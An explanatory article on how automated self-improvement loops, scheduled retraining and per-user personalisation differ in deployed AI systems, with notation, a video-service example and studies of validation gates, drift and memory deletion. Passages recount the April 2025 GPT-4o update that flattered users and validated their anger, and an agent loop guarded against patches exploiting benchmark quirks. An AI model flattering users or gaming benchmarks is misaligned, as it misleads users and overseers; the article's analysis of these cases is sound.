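# How automated self-improvement loops differ from scheduled retraining and per-user personalisation in deployed AI systems

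## What can change in a deployed AI system

A deployed AI system is one that people use for real purposes, such as a video service's homepage recommender, a chatbot or a bank's fraud filter. Many of these systems behave differently from one month to the next, for different reasons. Under scheduled retraining, the operator reruns the same training procedure on newer data, at set times or when a monitor triggers it. Under request-time personalisation, the system changes its output for one user by changing the model's input, while the model stays the same. Under closed-loop search, a repeated process generates changes to the system, scores them by their results in live use, keeps the best ones and starts the next round from there. People often call this last process self-improvement, but they also use that term for many other things.

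Automated self-improvement, scheduled retraining and per-user personalisation are properties of layers within a system, and one product can have all three at once. One therefore has to ask which layer changed and how, rather than which of the three the product is.

### A video service

Every night, an imaginary video service retrains its ranking model, which orders the videos on each viewer's homepage. When a viewer opens the app, the service sends the viewer's recent history to the model along with the request. An AI agent (a language model that can write code and launch jobs) also proposes changes to the ranking model. The service tests some of these changes on a share of its live traffic and keeps those that perform best.

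Real services come close to this. *TubiFM* (Salle, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a ranker that the streaming service Tubi retrains daily and tests on randomly chosen viewers. The ranker takes each viewer's history as a sequence of tokens. According to *DRanker* (2026), Disney retrains its Disney+ homepage ranker frequently during the week, and that ranker scores each title using the viewer's engagement history and current session. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a counterpart to the agent at YouTube, and the symbols below are derived from that paper's two-level notation.

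### Notation

The output of the system is

y = f(x, u; θ, Φ)

and the weights in it come from training:

θ = Train(D, Φ)

One viewer of the imaginary service, Ines, will serve to fill in the symbols.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the video service |
|---|---|---|
| x | The request | Ines's television asks for a homepage at nine on a Tuesday evening |
| u | User state: what the system holds about one user and supplies to the model with a request | The last fifty videos Ines opened, and how long she watched each |
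| y | The output | The videos on her homepage, in order |
| D | The training data | Ninety days of viewing logs from all viewers |
| θ | Weights: the numbers in the model that training sets | The ranker's parameters |
| Φ | Configuration: everything engineers choose rather than train | The network's architecture, the training objective, the code that builds the page, a cap on videos from one channel |
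| M | Production outcome: a result from real users or real work after a change goes live | Average viewing time per viewer over a week |

In personalisation, the viewer's history u varies while the model θ and configuration Φ stay the same, so two viewers with different histories who send the same request at the same moment get different lists. Retraining varies the training data D. Last night's run replaced D with a newer D′, kept Φ, and produced θ′ = Train(D′, Φ). The agent's loop varies Φ. It takes several configurations (Φ₁, Φ₂ and so on), trains a model for each if the change requires it, serves them to viewers, and picks the configuration with the highest value of the metric M.

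A change to Φ, such as a new architecture or training objective, usually changes the weights θ too. New weights on the server are therefore not evidence that a scheduled retraining run, rather than a search, produced them.

Weights and configuration are both *artifacts*, meaning anything stored that determines how the system treats all its users. Ines's history is stored too, but it affects only her, so it is user state. This distinction can be hard to see in language-model agents. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into a model and a harness, which consists of the tools, context, memory, skills and code around the model. That list puts memory alongside code, but a memory belongs to u if only one person's requests draw on it and is an artifact if every user's requests do.

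The symbols also do not vary independently. When Ines finishes a documentary, the service adds that event to u at once and to D that night, along with everyone else's events. D records only how viewers responded to what the ranker showed them, so today's θ affects tomorrow's training data.

### Scoring and adopting a change

A *candidate change* is a proposed alternative to the current configuration that the service has not yet adopted. Suppose the agent proposes that the ranker weigh last evening's viewing more heavily than older history. Testing every such idea on live viewers would take weeks and give some of them bad homepages, so the service first computes a *proxy metric*, a score that is easier to obtain and stands in for the production outcome. For each of several thousand viewers, it might hide from the new ranker one video the viewer went on to watch, then count how often the ranker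 places that video in its top eight.

Candidates that pass go into an *A/B test*, an experiment that assigns users at random to two versions and compares their outcomes. For a week, half the test viewers get the old ranker and half get the new one. Random assignment makes the two groups similar in taste, and testing both rankers in the same week exposes the groups to the same holidays and new releases. A difference in viewing time too large to be chance can therefore be attributed to the ranker. *Promotion* is the decision to make a candidate the version that serves users.

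An offline proxy metric can show a much larger gain than the live outcome it stands in for. For ranking individual titles, Salle and colleagues found that their model put the right title in the top eight 41.2% more often than the strongest baseline they trained. In a week-long live test on the same task, it increased viewing time by 0.14%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The two results are consistent because the baselines differed, but the live result could not have been predicted from the offline one. The offline baseline was a single published architecture, while the live baseline was Tubi's full production system, which has more than a dozen components that fetch titles and a separate model that ranks them.

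Live tests can also produce proxy measures. A subscription service mainly wants to know whether members stay, but most product changes affect retention too little for an ordinary experiment to detect. Experimenters therefore measure engagement instead, a practice that Chou (2026) analyses and applies at Netflix in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*. The viewing time in the table is also a proxy in this sense, but it counts as a production outcome because it comes from real viewers using the changed system, unlike a score that the service computes from old logs.

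### Four questions

Four questions are enough to tell the processes apart in most cases:

1. What persists after the request?
2. Were alternatives compared?
3. What scored them?
4. Did the score decide which one persisted?

A chatbot that drafts an answer, criticises it and rewrites it before replying improves that answer without changing the system. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) calls this local improvement and separates it from persistent adaptation, which carries an update into later interactions. Persistent changes also differ in whom they affect. Ines's session in the app adds to her own history and leaves everyone else's homepage unchanged, while the nightly run gives every viewer a ranker with new weights.

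The other three questions match the steps of the loop that Zhou and colleagues formalise, in which one function generates a candidate, a second returns it with feedback, and a third decides what the next round starts from. The nightly run produces one new model, which the service installs without choosing between versions.

Training is itself a search, in which the optimiser compares possible weights and prefers those with lower error, so the second question is not enough on its own. This search takes place inside Train and scores weights by their error on the logged data D, and no viewer ever used the rejected weights.

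The third question also separates the agent's loop from similar loops that are scored offline. *Try Before You Evolve* (2026) describes agents that rewrite a recommender's training code, for instance by swapping its loss function, and keep a rewrite only if the retrained model ranks better on choices it did not see in training. Like the agent's loop, this one retains changes and uses a score to choose between versions. Because the score is computed offline, the loop could run for a month without measuring whether anyone watches more. The paper's subtitle nonetheless includes the phrase "recursive self-improvement".

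Fourth, a score may determine whether a change launches or only inform the decision. Chou studies a rule that launches a change whenever its combined score is significantly above zero, so no person has to decide once the rule is in place. At OpenAI, people made the decision in April 2025 to launch a new version of GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version had good offline results and did well in a small A/B test, but some of the company's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) recounts how people weighed the results against the testers' concerns and chose to launch. Three days after completing the rollout, the company began to withdraw the update because it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger.

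None of the four questions can be answered from the usual terms alone. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) found "self-improvement" applied to everything from a model that revises its own draft to a system that conducts AI research. "Retraining" is also ambiguous. OpenAI's developer guide *Self-Evolving Agents* has "autonomous agent retraining" in its title, but the loop it describes optimises an agent's prompt using automatic graders.

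### One viewer, one Tuesday

On Monday evening a sailing documentary sits fourteenth on Ines's homepage. On Tuesday evening it sits second. Three things have happened in between.

After seeing Monday's page, she watched two films about the sea, and the service added them to her history. At three in the morning, the nightly run trained on logs that now included Monday, when documentaries were popular with viewers generally. At ten on Tuesday, an A/B test ended in favour of the agent's idea about the previous evening's viewing, so the service adopted it and gave everyone a ranker trained under the new configuration.

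Ines sees none of this. The move from fourteenth to second is consistent with any one of the three causes, any two, or all three, which makes seven possibilities, and there are more because x may have changed as well. Tubi's ranker takes the day of the week and the hour as part of its input, so it can order the same titles differently on a Tuesday even with the same weights, configuration and history. She can't identify the cause from the fact that Tuesday's page was better either, because a longer history, fresher data and a winning configuration can each improve a page.

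An engineer at the service can do more, provided that it has kept the old versions. She can replay Tuesday's request with some ingredients swapped back to Monday's. With invented figures, the replays might come out like this:

| Viewing history | Training data | Configuration | Position of the documentary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Monday | Monday | 14 |
| Tuesday | Monday | Monday | 8 |
| Tuesday | Tuesday | Monday | 5 |
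| Tuesday | Tuesday | Tuesday | 2 |
| Monday | Tuesday | Tuesday | 11 |

The replays show that all three changes mattered, but they do not give each one a fixed share of the result. Updating the history accounts for a rise of six places (14 to 8) if the engineer does it first and nine (11 to 2) if she does it last. The update has more effect last because the new configuration, once in place, gives more weight to recent viewing, including the two films about the sea.

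Comparing viewers can also be misleading. During the test week, a neighbour with exactly Ines's history could have seen a different page because the A/B test had randomly assigned him to the other group. That would look like personalisation, but the difference would be in Φ.

The timing of a change gives an outsider some evidence of what changed. Facebook now lets people type what they want more or less of, and Meta's *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026) says that recommendations adapt within the same session. Such a fast response to one person's words suggests a change in u. The announcement also says that the algorithms "keep getting more relevant and responsive over time", which could result from longer histories, regular retraining or new configurations. Any of these could also explain why a YouTube help page calls its recommender "constantly evolving, learning every day".

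Outside auditors try to keep the user (u) roughly constant from one audit to the next by running automated accounts that follow a script. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated such work in early 2025, more than three and a half years after its reference study, and reported both changed findings and trouble reproducing the original set-up. Scripted accounts can make personalisation a less likely explanation for changed findings, but they cannot show whether the cause was new data, a new configuration or a change in what people upload.

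Changes in what users do can also lead to changes in a model's weights. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a large field experiment on a short-video platform around a campaign that promoted particular content. Although the campaign was aimed at viewers, it revealed demand that routine use had not, and the algorithm updated its policy in response to the resulting data after the campaign ended. This reinforced the engagement loops that the campaign was meant to weaken. Someone who compared only the periods before and after the campaign might well have concluded that viewers' tastes had shifted.

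OpenAI's April 2025 update shows that causes can be hard to separate even for the people who made the changes. The update combined work on user feedback, memory and fresher data. The feedback work added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which changed the training objective and therefore Φ. The fresher data changed D, and the memory work concerned how the model uses u. Each change had looked beneficial when tested individually. Although OpenAI could compare the old and new versions, its early assessment was only that each change "may have played a part".

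## Scheduled retraining

The nightly run at Ines's video service follows a rule that fits on one line:

θₜ = Train(Dₜ, Φ)

Here t is the run number. Scheduled retraining applies this rule repeatedly, with new data each time and the same configuration Φ. If an engineer gives the ranker a new input on a Wednesday, that night's run applies the configuration change, and the schedule resumes on Thursday with the new Φ.

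Many operators start each run from the previous weights instead of from scratch, so the rule becomes θₜ = Train(Dₜ, θₜ₋₁, Φ). *X-split Argus* (2026) describes a click-prediction model that its operator trains further every day on outcomes from the latest three days. Older data still has some influence on the model through the previous weights, but the procedure is as fixed as when training from scratch.

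### From trigger to rollback

Google Cloud's *MLOps*, a guide to running machine learning in production, gives the standard engineering description of scheduled retraining, which it calls "continuous training". It separates automatic retraining on new data (level 1) from a system that also builds, tests and deploys new versions of the pipeline automatically (level 2), which matches the distinction between D and Φ. Even at level 2, data scientists supply the new ideas.

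The guide lists five triggers that can start a run: a person's request, a schedule, the arrival of new data, a drop in the model's performance, and a marked change in the statistics of its inputs. The trigger determines when Train runs but does not change the procedure. For example, Google Cloud's *Build a pipeline for continuous model training* sets up a single pipeline that can run periodically or whenever someone adds data.

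The pipeline then collects its window of data and checks it. If an expected column is missing or contains invalid values, the run stops so that people can investigate. If the columns are intact but their statistics have shifted, the shift is a reason to retrain, according to the guide.

After training, the new model goes through a validation gate. If it passes, the operator releases it to a small share of traffic (a *canary* deployment) or runs an A/B test before giving it to everyone. The pipeline also records every run, including a pointer to the previous model, so that the operator can roll back. Rolling back restores the old θ but does not change D. The logs still contain what viewers did while the bad model was serving them, and the next run will train on that data unless someone removes it.

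### The validation gate

Let θ be the current weights and θ′ the new ones. Let H be a set of recent examples that neither model trained on, and let q be an offline metric on which higher is better. The gate promotes θ′ if

q(θ′, H) ≥ a  and  q(θ′, H) − q(θ, H) ≥ d

and otherwise keeps θ. The number a is an absolute floor, and d is the smallest acceptable change from the current model. TensorFlow's *model validations*, part of the documentation for Google's machine-learning library, calls them the value threshold and the change threshold.

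Teams differ mainly in their choice of d. In the sample code of TensorFlow's *The Evaluator TFX Pipeline Component*, the metric is accuracy, the floor is 0.5 and d is −0.0000000001, so a tie passes. The code applies both tests to all of H and to separate slices of it, because a model can improve on average while getting worse for one group. In Google Cloud's guide, the new model should perform better than the current one, so a tie fails. MLflow, another tool for managing models, lets a team require a minimum improvement. Since H is recent, a current model that has gone stale will score lower on it, which makes the gate easier for the new model to pass.

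A gate somewhat resembles a search because it chooses between two versions, but both come from the same Φ. The gate also chooses using logged data, before any viewer has received a page from θ′.

*Trinity* (Zheng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares daily retraining with and without checks on each new model. Microsoft was moving users of its MSN pages to a new layout, for which it had little data. Each day the team trained a new model and adopted it only if it had a higher AUC than the current one and its ratio of actual to predicted clicks stayed about as close to 1. AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen clicked item above a randomly chosen unclicked one, so 0.5 is chance. Over seven test days in the new layout, the model retrained with these checks had an AUC of 0.726 and a click ratio of 0.95. Without the checks, the AUC was 0.543 and the ratio 0.12, which means the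 model predicted about eight times as many clicks as users made. In the old layout, where data was plentiful, the checks made much less difference, with an AUC of 0.869 with them and 0.852 without.

One week is a short test, and the algorithm as printed scores the new model on the same day's data that trained it, which gives it an unfair advantage over the old model. A gate should compare the two models on data that neither was trained on.

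### What newer data can repair

Suppose that the video service has a very simple model, which estimates how often viewers click on a banner for a new series. Every night it divides clicks by displays over the last 30 days, and the service shows the banner equally often each day. The true click rate has been 10% for months. Then a trailer becomes popular and the rate jumps to 16%. After k days, for k up to 30, the estimate is

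10% + (k/30) × 6 percentage points

which gives 12% after 10 days, 14% after 20 and 16% after 30. The artifact has changed on thirty consecutive nights, although nobody has compared two designs.

A gate would not have changed this. On the tenth night, the new estimate is 12.0% and the old one is 11.8%. If the gate tests both against the next day's click rate of 16%, the new estimate passes because it is slightly closer.

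The delay comes from the 30-day window, which is part of Φ. With a seven-day window, the estimate would reach 16% within a week, but at 1,000 displays a day its random error would double, from about 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points. Someone may well prefer the shorter window despite the larger error, but the nightly run will never generate a proposal to switch.

The nightly run also cannot supply a missing feature. Suppose the 16% averages 14% on weekdays and 21% at weekends. The model has no input for the day of the week, so its estimate is two points too high on weekdays and five points too low at weekends. Another year of nightly runs will reproduce both errors. Retraining cannot correct a wrong objective either. If the service's goal is for people to finish the series, a precise estimate of clicks may lead it to favour a misleading banner. The architecture also sets a limit, because a single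 average gives Ines and her neighbour the same estimate however much data goes into it.

When Zheng and colleagues replaced the core of their network with an earlier design in the MSN tests and trained it on data from the same period, its AUC in the new layout fell from 0.726 to 0.616.

### Calendars and drift monitors

The jump in the click rate is an example of *concept drift*, a change in the relation between a model's inputs and the correct answer. It seems natural to retrain when drift appears rather than on fixed dates. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, tested this in 3,933 simulated runs. The main experiments used streams of 10,000 artificial examples, with the drift beginning halfway, and allowed each policy 5, 10 or 20 retrainings in total. One policy followed a calendar. Another retrained when the recent error rate crossed a threshold. A third used ADWIN, a statistical test for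 a change in the average error. With weights frozen between retrainings, accuracy after the drift began was as follows:

| Trigger | Sudden change | Gradual change | Back-and-forth change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

Retraining on a fixed schedule performed best under sudden and gradual change. It did worse under back-and-forth change, but not by a statistically significant margin. Retraining triggered by an error threshold tended to react to noise. When retraining was quick, this method used an average of 11.7 runs before the drift and had none left afterwards. The ADWIN drift detector triggered retraining too rarely, and under gradual change it used only 30% of the runs it was allowed.

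Much of this depends on the cap. A team that could pay for extra runs would lose money to false alarms but could still retrain when the real change came. Dasari also used a linear model and assumed that the correct answer arrives immediately after each prediction, whereas it can take years to learn whether a borrower will default on a loan.

*Prepared for the Unknown* (2025) compares monthly retraining with drift-triggered retraining for forecasts of computing capacity. Drift-triggered retraining halved the number of retraining runs and gave lower error on half of the series. For one machine, however, forecasts were usually much more accurate with monthly retraining, possibly because the drift detector missed some changes.

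Monitors that track only the inputs can also raise an alarm when the model is still working well. In a set of card-fraud records that Dasari considered using, 190 of 428 inputs had shifted significantly by the midpoint, yet the model's accuracy did not consistently fall. Retraining in response to an alarm can also make the problem worse. If a new scanner is producing faulty images, for example, a model trained on them will learn the fault. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a review of systems that read tissue slides, recommends finding the root cause of a shift before deciding whether to retrain.

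### How often retraining pays

Each run costs money, and each day without one may cost accuracy. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) treats the choice of schedule as a trade-off between these costs. In a simple version, a run costs R, and the daily loss from stale weights grows by c for every day since the last run. Retraining every T days then costs about R/T + cT/2 a day, which is lowest when

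T = √(2R/c)

If a run costs $200 and the daily loss grows by $4 each day, the best interval between runs is ten days. If a run costs four times as much, the best interval only doubles. When c, the rate at which the daily loss grows, is close to zero, hardly any schedule is worth its cost. The studies below suggest that c varies a great deal between applications.

Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, worked with records of 409,307 visits to a children's hospital in Perth. Their model estimates each child's probability of admission on arrival, and the sum of these probabilities is a forecast of the beds needed that day. They replayed five years of visits in order, with nine retraining intervals and one model that they never retrained. The hospital admitted about 38 children a day. A selection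 of the results:

| Retraining interval | Average error in daily beds | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 2.57 | 0.843 |
| Monthly | 2.73 | 0.844 |
| Two months | 2.88 | 0.841 |
| Three months | 3.69 | 0.842 |
| One year | 4.08 | 0.837 |
| Never | 7.69 | 0.822 |

The difference between weekly and monthly retraining was not statistically significant, and monthly retraining used a quarter of the computation. Most of the added error from never retraining came late. By 2024, the model that was never retrained was off by 10.6 beds a day, compared with 1.8 for the model retrained weekly. Patients and admission patterns had changed most from early 2022, when Western Australia had its largest wave of COVID-19.

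AUC barely reflects any of this because it measures only whether the model ranks likelier admissions above less likely ones. The frozen model could still rank them fairly well while badly underestimating the total, so a gate or monitor that used AUC alone would have understated the problem. Some error also remained under every schedule. Even with weekly retraining, the forecasts were worse in periods when arrivals fluctuated more (a correlation of 0.77). All of these results come from old records, and no bed manager has yet acted on the forecasts.

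*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* also replayed hospital admissions, over six years, but found less benefit from more frequent retraining. The AUC was 0.875 with no retraining, 0.893 with retraining every six months and 0.892 with retraining every three months.

When conditions are stable, retraining may bring no measurable improvement. *Machine learning and clinician predictions of antibiotic resistance in Enterobacterales bloodstream infections* compared an original model, a fully retrained one and an incrementally updated one on data from 2023. Resistance rates had barely changed, and the three performed about equally well. Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, tested ten models on daily Walmart sales and on weekly sales from online retailers. With no retraining for a year, most models'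 point forecasts worsened by less than 5%. Forecasts of the range of likely sales worsened slightly more. Retraining monthly instead of weekly often cut computing time by about 75%.

Zanotti attributes this to stable demand. It probably also helped that the models' inputs included recent sales, so a model with year-old weights could still respond to last week's figures.

Keeping user histories up to date did not fully replace retraining in two tests on recommendation and advertising systems. *X-split Argus* updated the histories but froze the model's weights, and over gaps of up to four days the model's advantage over the existing production system shrank by about 0.05 percentage points a day. In *Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking* (2026), using summaries of user histories that were five days old reduced the model's gain by 0.38 points, and using a six-month-old model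 reduced it by 3.40 points. The paper concludes that regular retraining matters much more than refreshing the summaries quickly. But the two delays are very different in length. Per day of delay, the old summaries reduced the gain by about 0.08 points and the old model by about 0.02, so the figures do not settle which an operator should refresh more often.

### Updates within minutes

Nothing in the retraining rule sets a minimum interval. In *online learning*, the system adjusts its weights with each small batch of new events:

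θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ; Bₜ)

Bₜ is the latest batch, L is the training error, ∇L is the direction in which the error rises fastest, and η is the step size. L, η and the network's architecture all belong to Φ and stay fixed. This is the nightly rule, starting from the previous weights and using minutes of data instead of months.

In *Monolith*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2022) describe ByteDance's online training system and criticise the general-purpose tools of the time for keeping training and serving completely separate. *CS3* (2026) describes online learning as widely adopted in industrial recommendation. In the process it describes, the service shows an item, waits for the user's response, trains on the resulting log entry, and periodically copies the new weights to the servers that answer requests. The wait is necessary because, in the first few moments, the system cannot distinguish a video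 the user will ignore from one they will click later. *RankGR* (2026) describes a recommender that copies its weights every hour.

Yandex Music retrains its recommendation model every ten minutes. According to its *Sona Technical Report* (2026), the service groups a listener's plays, skips and likes into sessions, allowing at least 15 minutes for responses to arrive. It then reconstructs the listening history the model had when it chose each track, because a later history would include information the model did not have at the time. The median time from a listener's action to serving a model trained on it is 45 minutes, and the 99th percentile is 60 minutes. The trainer receives a new version of a larger model, which supplies some of the training targets, once a day.

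The fastest-updating part of Meta's system for Instagram Reels is a table of embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each video. *Memory Layer* (Na, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a redesign that cut the time a new embedding takes to reach the serving model from about five minutes to about 20 seconds. Engagement with new videos rose by 5–6%. The redesign also let the model score every video, when it had previously missed 4% of them, so the increase can't be attributed to speed alone.

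There is less evidence on how much faster updates help than on how to achieve them. In Dasari's simulations, a model that updated after every example did about as well without full retraining as with full retraining started by any of the three triggers. None of the 54 comparisons showed a practically important difference, though again the simulations covered only a linear model that received answers immediately. Yandex reports a 4.53% rise in active users from an A/B test of its new system, but the test compared a new architecture with the old one and did not isolate the effect of the ten-minute updates.

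Fast updates also carry bad data into the weights quickly. The Yandex pipeline filters out bots and fraud before training, and drops sessions that came from experimental models so that their recommendations do not feed back into the training data. Several versions of the recommender can train on the same stream of events at once, each with its own definition of a session and its own filters. One serves listeners while the others are candidates under evaluation. The ten-minute loop keeps all of them up to date but does not determine which one serves listeners.

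## Per-user personalisation

However often the video service retrains its ranker, all of its viewers get the same new weights. Ines's homepage differs from her neighbour's because the service sends each viewer's own history along with the request. In the notation used so far, request-time personalisation is

y = f(x, u; θ, Φ), with θ and Φ fixed

"Request-time" refers to when u affects the output. The service may have written u a minute earlier or a year earlier.

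### How user state reaches the model

In a recommender, u is usually a list of recent events. When Ines opens the app, the service looks up her last fifty videos, turns each one into numbers (which video, how long she watched, how long ago) and passes them to the ranker along with the titles it might show. The ranker scores each title, and the service sorts them by score. After she watches two films about the sea, they replace the two oldest entries on the list, and the same ranker now gives the sailing documentary a higher score.

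A language model takes text as input, so a chatbot can include u as a short profile of the user, placed in the prompt before the question. In May 2025 the programmer Simon Willison passed on findings by Johann Rehberger that ChatGPT kept a summary of each user's past conversations, updated it often, and inserted it into the context of every new chat. OpenAI's *Dreaming* gives the example of a question about flash equipment for an underwater camera. The answer without memory is a general checklist, but when memory adds the user's camera, housing and lights to the prompt, the answer names a trigger that fits them.

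A short profile leaves out most of what a user has said, so some assistants also search old conversations and add relevant passages to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, the chatbot Claude has both mechanisms. It saves individual topics as the user chats, so a new deadline mentioned in one conversation is included in the next. On paid plans, it can also search past chats when the user asks about them, and the search appears in the conversation as a tool call.

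### Memory that persists

A chatbot with memory might seem to break the definition, because what a user says this month changes how it behaves next month. ChatGPT's memory can change even when nobody is using it. OpenAI describes a background process that goes through a user's chats and updates its saved memories. For example, a note that the user is planning a trip in July is later rewritten to say that the trip took place.

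The definition requires only that θ and Φ stay fixed, and u may change as much as it likes. The writing step can be put in symbols too:

u′ = Save(u, x, y; θ, Φ)

Save is the procedure that updates one user's record after an exchange. Running it on Ines's chats changes her record, but Save itself belongs to Φ, so replacing it with a better procedure changes the configuration for everyone.

OpenAI has changed how ChatGPT saves memories at least twice. In 2024, ChatGPT saved them only during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as "remember that". In April 2025, OpenAI added the first version of a background process for saving memories, and in 2026 it launched a new memory system built on that process. If ChatGPT remembers more about a user in 2026, the reason may be a longer record, a newer way of saving memories, or both. Memory may also have contributed to the flattery in the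 April 2025 model update.

### Records and trained parameters

Some personalised systems save nothing new about the user after a request. For example, the user may let a temporary chat in ChatGPT draw on existing memories, but the chat can run without creating or updating any. Other systems save a record, such as Ines's viewing history or Claude's saved topics. Both kinds strictly meet the definition, because the user's data enters as input and the shared weights and configuration stay the same.

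A system can also train parameters for one user. A *user embedding* is a list of perhaps 64 numbers that training adjusts until the model's predictions fit that user's behaviour. A *per-user adapter* is a small set of extra weights that the service loads when that user sends a request. In the common low-rank form, known as LoRA, training leaves a layer's original weights unchanged and learns two thin matrices whose product is added to them. A 4,096 × 4,096 layer has about 16.8 million weights, while an adapter made of a 4,096 × 8 matrix and an 8 × 4,096 matrix has 65,536, or about 0.4% as many.

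Trained parameters do not fit the definition neatly. They are weights in the sense that training sets their values, but they affect only one user, so they are not shared artifacts. Counting them as part of u works fairly well for an embedding, which the ranker receives as input alongside the request. It works badly for an adapter, because each user's request then passes through different weights, so more than the model's input changes. A per-user adapter is therefore personalisation, but not request-time personalisation in the strict sense.

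A text record can move to another model. Anthropic, for example, offers an experimental feature for importing memories from other companies' assistants and exporting memories from Claude. An embedding or adapter works only with the weights it was trained alongside, so the service has to train a new one after a large enough retraining run.

### Testing for deletion and spillover

Two practical tests help to establish whether a change really belongs to one user.

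The *deletion test* checks whether deleting the user's record restores the default behaviour. The engineer deletes everything the service holds about Ines, repeats her request, and compares the result with what a new account gets. A chatbot's answers vary at random, so the engineer needs to compare many answers to the same question.

The *spillover test* checks whether Ines's record changes what any other user receives. The engineer replays the neighbour's request twice, once with the record in the system and once without it, and keeps everything else the same.

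| What the system keeps | Does deletion restore the default? | Does it affect other users? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | There is nothing to delete | No |
| A record for one user | Yes, if every copy goes | No, unless the operator also trains on it |
| An adapter trained with the shared weights frozen | Yes, because the original weights are intact | No |
| An embedding trained together with the shared weights | Yes, if new users get a standard default row | Not when serving, but its training also shaped the shared weights |

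According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a user who wants to remove every copy of a remembered detail has to delete both the saved memory and the chat where it first came up, then check the memory summary, archived chats, stored files and connected apps. The option "Don't mention this again" reduces future references but leaves the source in place. Turning memory off also leaves past chats in place, and ChatGPT may create new memories from them if the user turns memory back on. A deletion test could therefore pass on the day of the deletion and fail a month later.

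Similarly, deleting a conversation with Claude does not remove the memory entries that came from it. A full memory reset deletes all entries, but chat search has its own setting, so a user who resets memory and keeps the old chats may not have returned to the default.

Spillover usually happens through training. OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models if the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on. By default, it does not train on content from business and education workspaces. Suppose Ines's memories go into a training run. Her record still appears only in her own prompts, but it is also part of D, and the new θ is used for everyone. Deleting the record afterwards does not change the weights. In this case the personalisation layer passes both tests, and the spillover comes from retraining.

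A recommender can also have spillover without any retraining. If it picks videos for the neighbour by looking up what viewers with the closest embeddings to his have watched, Ines's row can change his homepage within seconds. A contextual bandit learns from each response which option suits which kind of user. It normally stores what it learns in shared parameters, in which case it also fails the spillover test. An agent's notes between tasks may serve one person or a whole company. Anthropic offers developers a tool that has Claude check a directory of such notes before starting a task, and whether this passes the test depends on who shares the directory.

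### Weights changed for a single request

Under *test-time training*, a system changes its weights after a request arrives and before it answers. Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving LLM Agents at Test-Time*, apply this to language models that have to choose the right software function to call. For each request, their method takes these steps:

1. It scores the possible actions and measures the gap between the top two. A small gap means that the model is uncertain.
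2. If the gap is below a threshold, the model writes one similar practice problem, with an answer.
3. The method trains a temporary LoRA adapter on that one example.
4. The adapted model answers the request.
5. The method restores the original weights.

Average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 54.66% to 60.14% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, with gains of 4.3 to 6.1 percentage points on each benchmark. Taking the majority answer from five attempts by the original model achieved part of this gain without any training, reaching 58.05%. A model with 7 billion parameters gained less, rising from 80.95% to 83.97% on the one benchmark where the team tested it.

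On that benchmark, the team also put the practice problem in the prompt instead of training the model on it. This raised accuracy by only about two points, compared with about six from training. The difference is a reason for the definition to distinguish changing a model's weights from giving it the same text as input.

Despite the paper's title, the system is no better after a thousand requests than after one, because the method discards every adapter. It isn't personalisation either, because the adapter depends on the request x and not on the user u, so two users who send the same request get the same treatment apart from random variation. Both tests are negative, provided that the server does not use the temporary weights to answer anyone else. Keeping each adapter for the user who triggered it would create per-user parameters, and merging the adapters into the shared weights would be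 online learning.

### Two layers in one agent

*Reglos* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant in which separate loops update its record of each user and the shared system. The language model that writes memories and answers questions stays frozen.

The inner loop maintains one user's memory. The model extracts facts from new messages, and another model call decides whether each fact is new, already known, a replacement for an older fact or an added detail. Each fact is stored with a pointer to its source, the date it applies to and the date the system learned it. If the user changes their mind, the system marks the old fact as no longer valid but does not erase it. A nightly pass rewrites the user's profile from the current facts. When the user asks a question, the system searches only that user's rows in the database.

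The outer loop changes the harness, the shared program that decides what to look up and how to present it to the model. Claude Code, a coding agent, studies records of failed answers and writes a patch. Codex, a second agent from another company, examines the same failures and rejects patches that exploit quirks of the benchmark. A fixed evaluator then decides whether the patch replaces the current harness.

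Requests to forget illustrate the difference between the layers. In an early version, if a user wrote "please forget that I take sertraline", the system stored this as an especially important memory, because the extraction prompt treated it as a request to remember. The system answered none of the nine development questions of this type correctly. The outer loop's first accepted change made the system expire the fact, record the request, and include an instruction not to rely on anything listed as forgotten. The system then answered eight of the nine questions correctly, and twelve of fourteen on a separate set. A user who asks Reglos to forget something changes their own u, while the patch changed Φ and therefore how such requests work for every user.

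When a user asks this system to forget a fact, both the expired fact and the request stay in the record, so forgetting is not deletion. The harness may respond to a related question by withholding all of the user's memory. The deletion test would require erasing the user's rows, which the app also allows. The inner loop should pass both tests because the model is frozen and the search covers only one user's rows, although Yang and colleagues did not run either test. The outer loop should fail both. One of its patches added a search model trained on 631 benchmark personas, and that model would keep ranking everyone's conversations after someone deleted all 631 records.

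The team developed the harness on PersonaMem-v2, a benchmark of personas with long chat histories and four-option questions. Four accepted changes to the harness raised accuracy on 1,317 validation questions from 54.2% to 60.7%. One of the four lowered accuracy from 57.1% to 56.4%, but it could still be accepted because the loop accepted or rejected changes at that stage using much smaller sets of questions.

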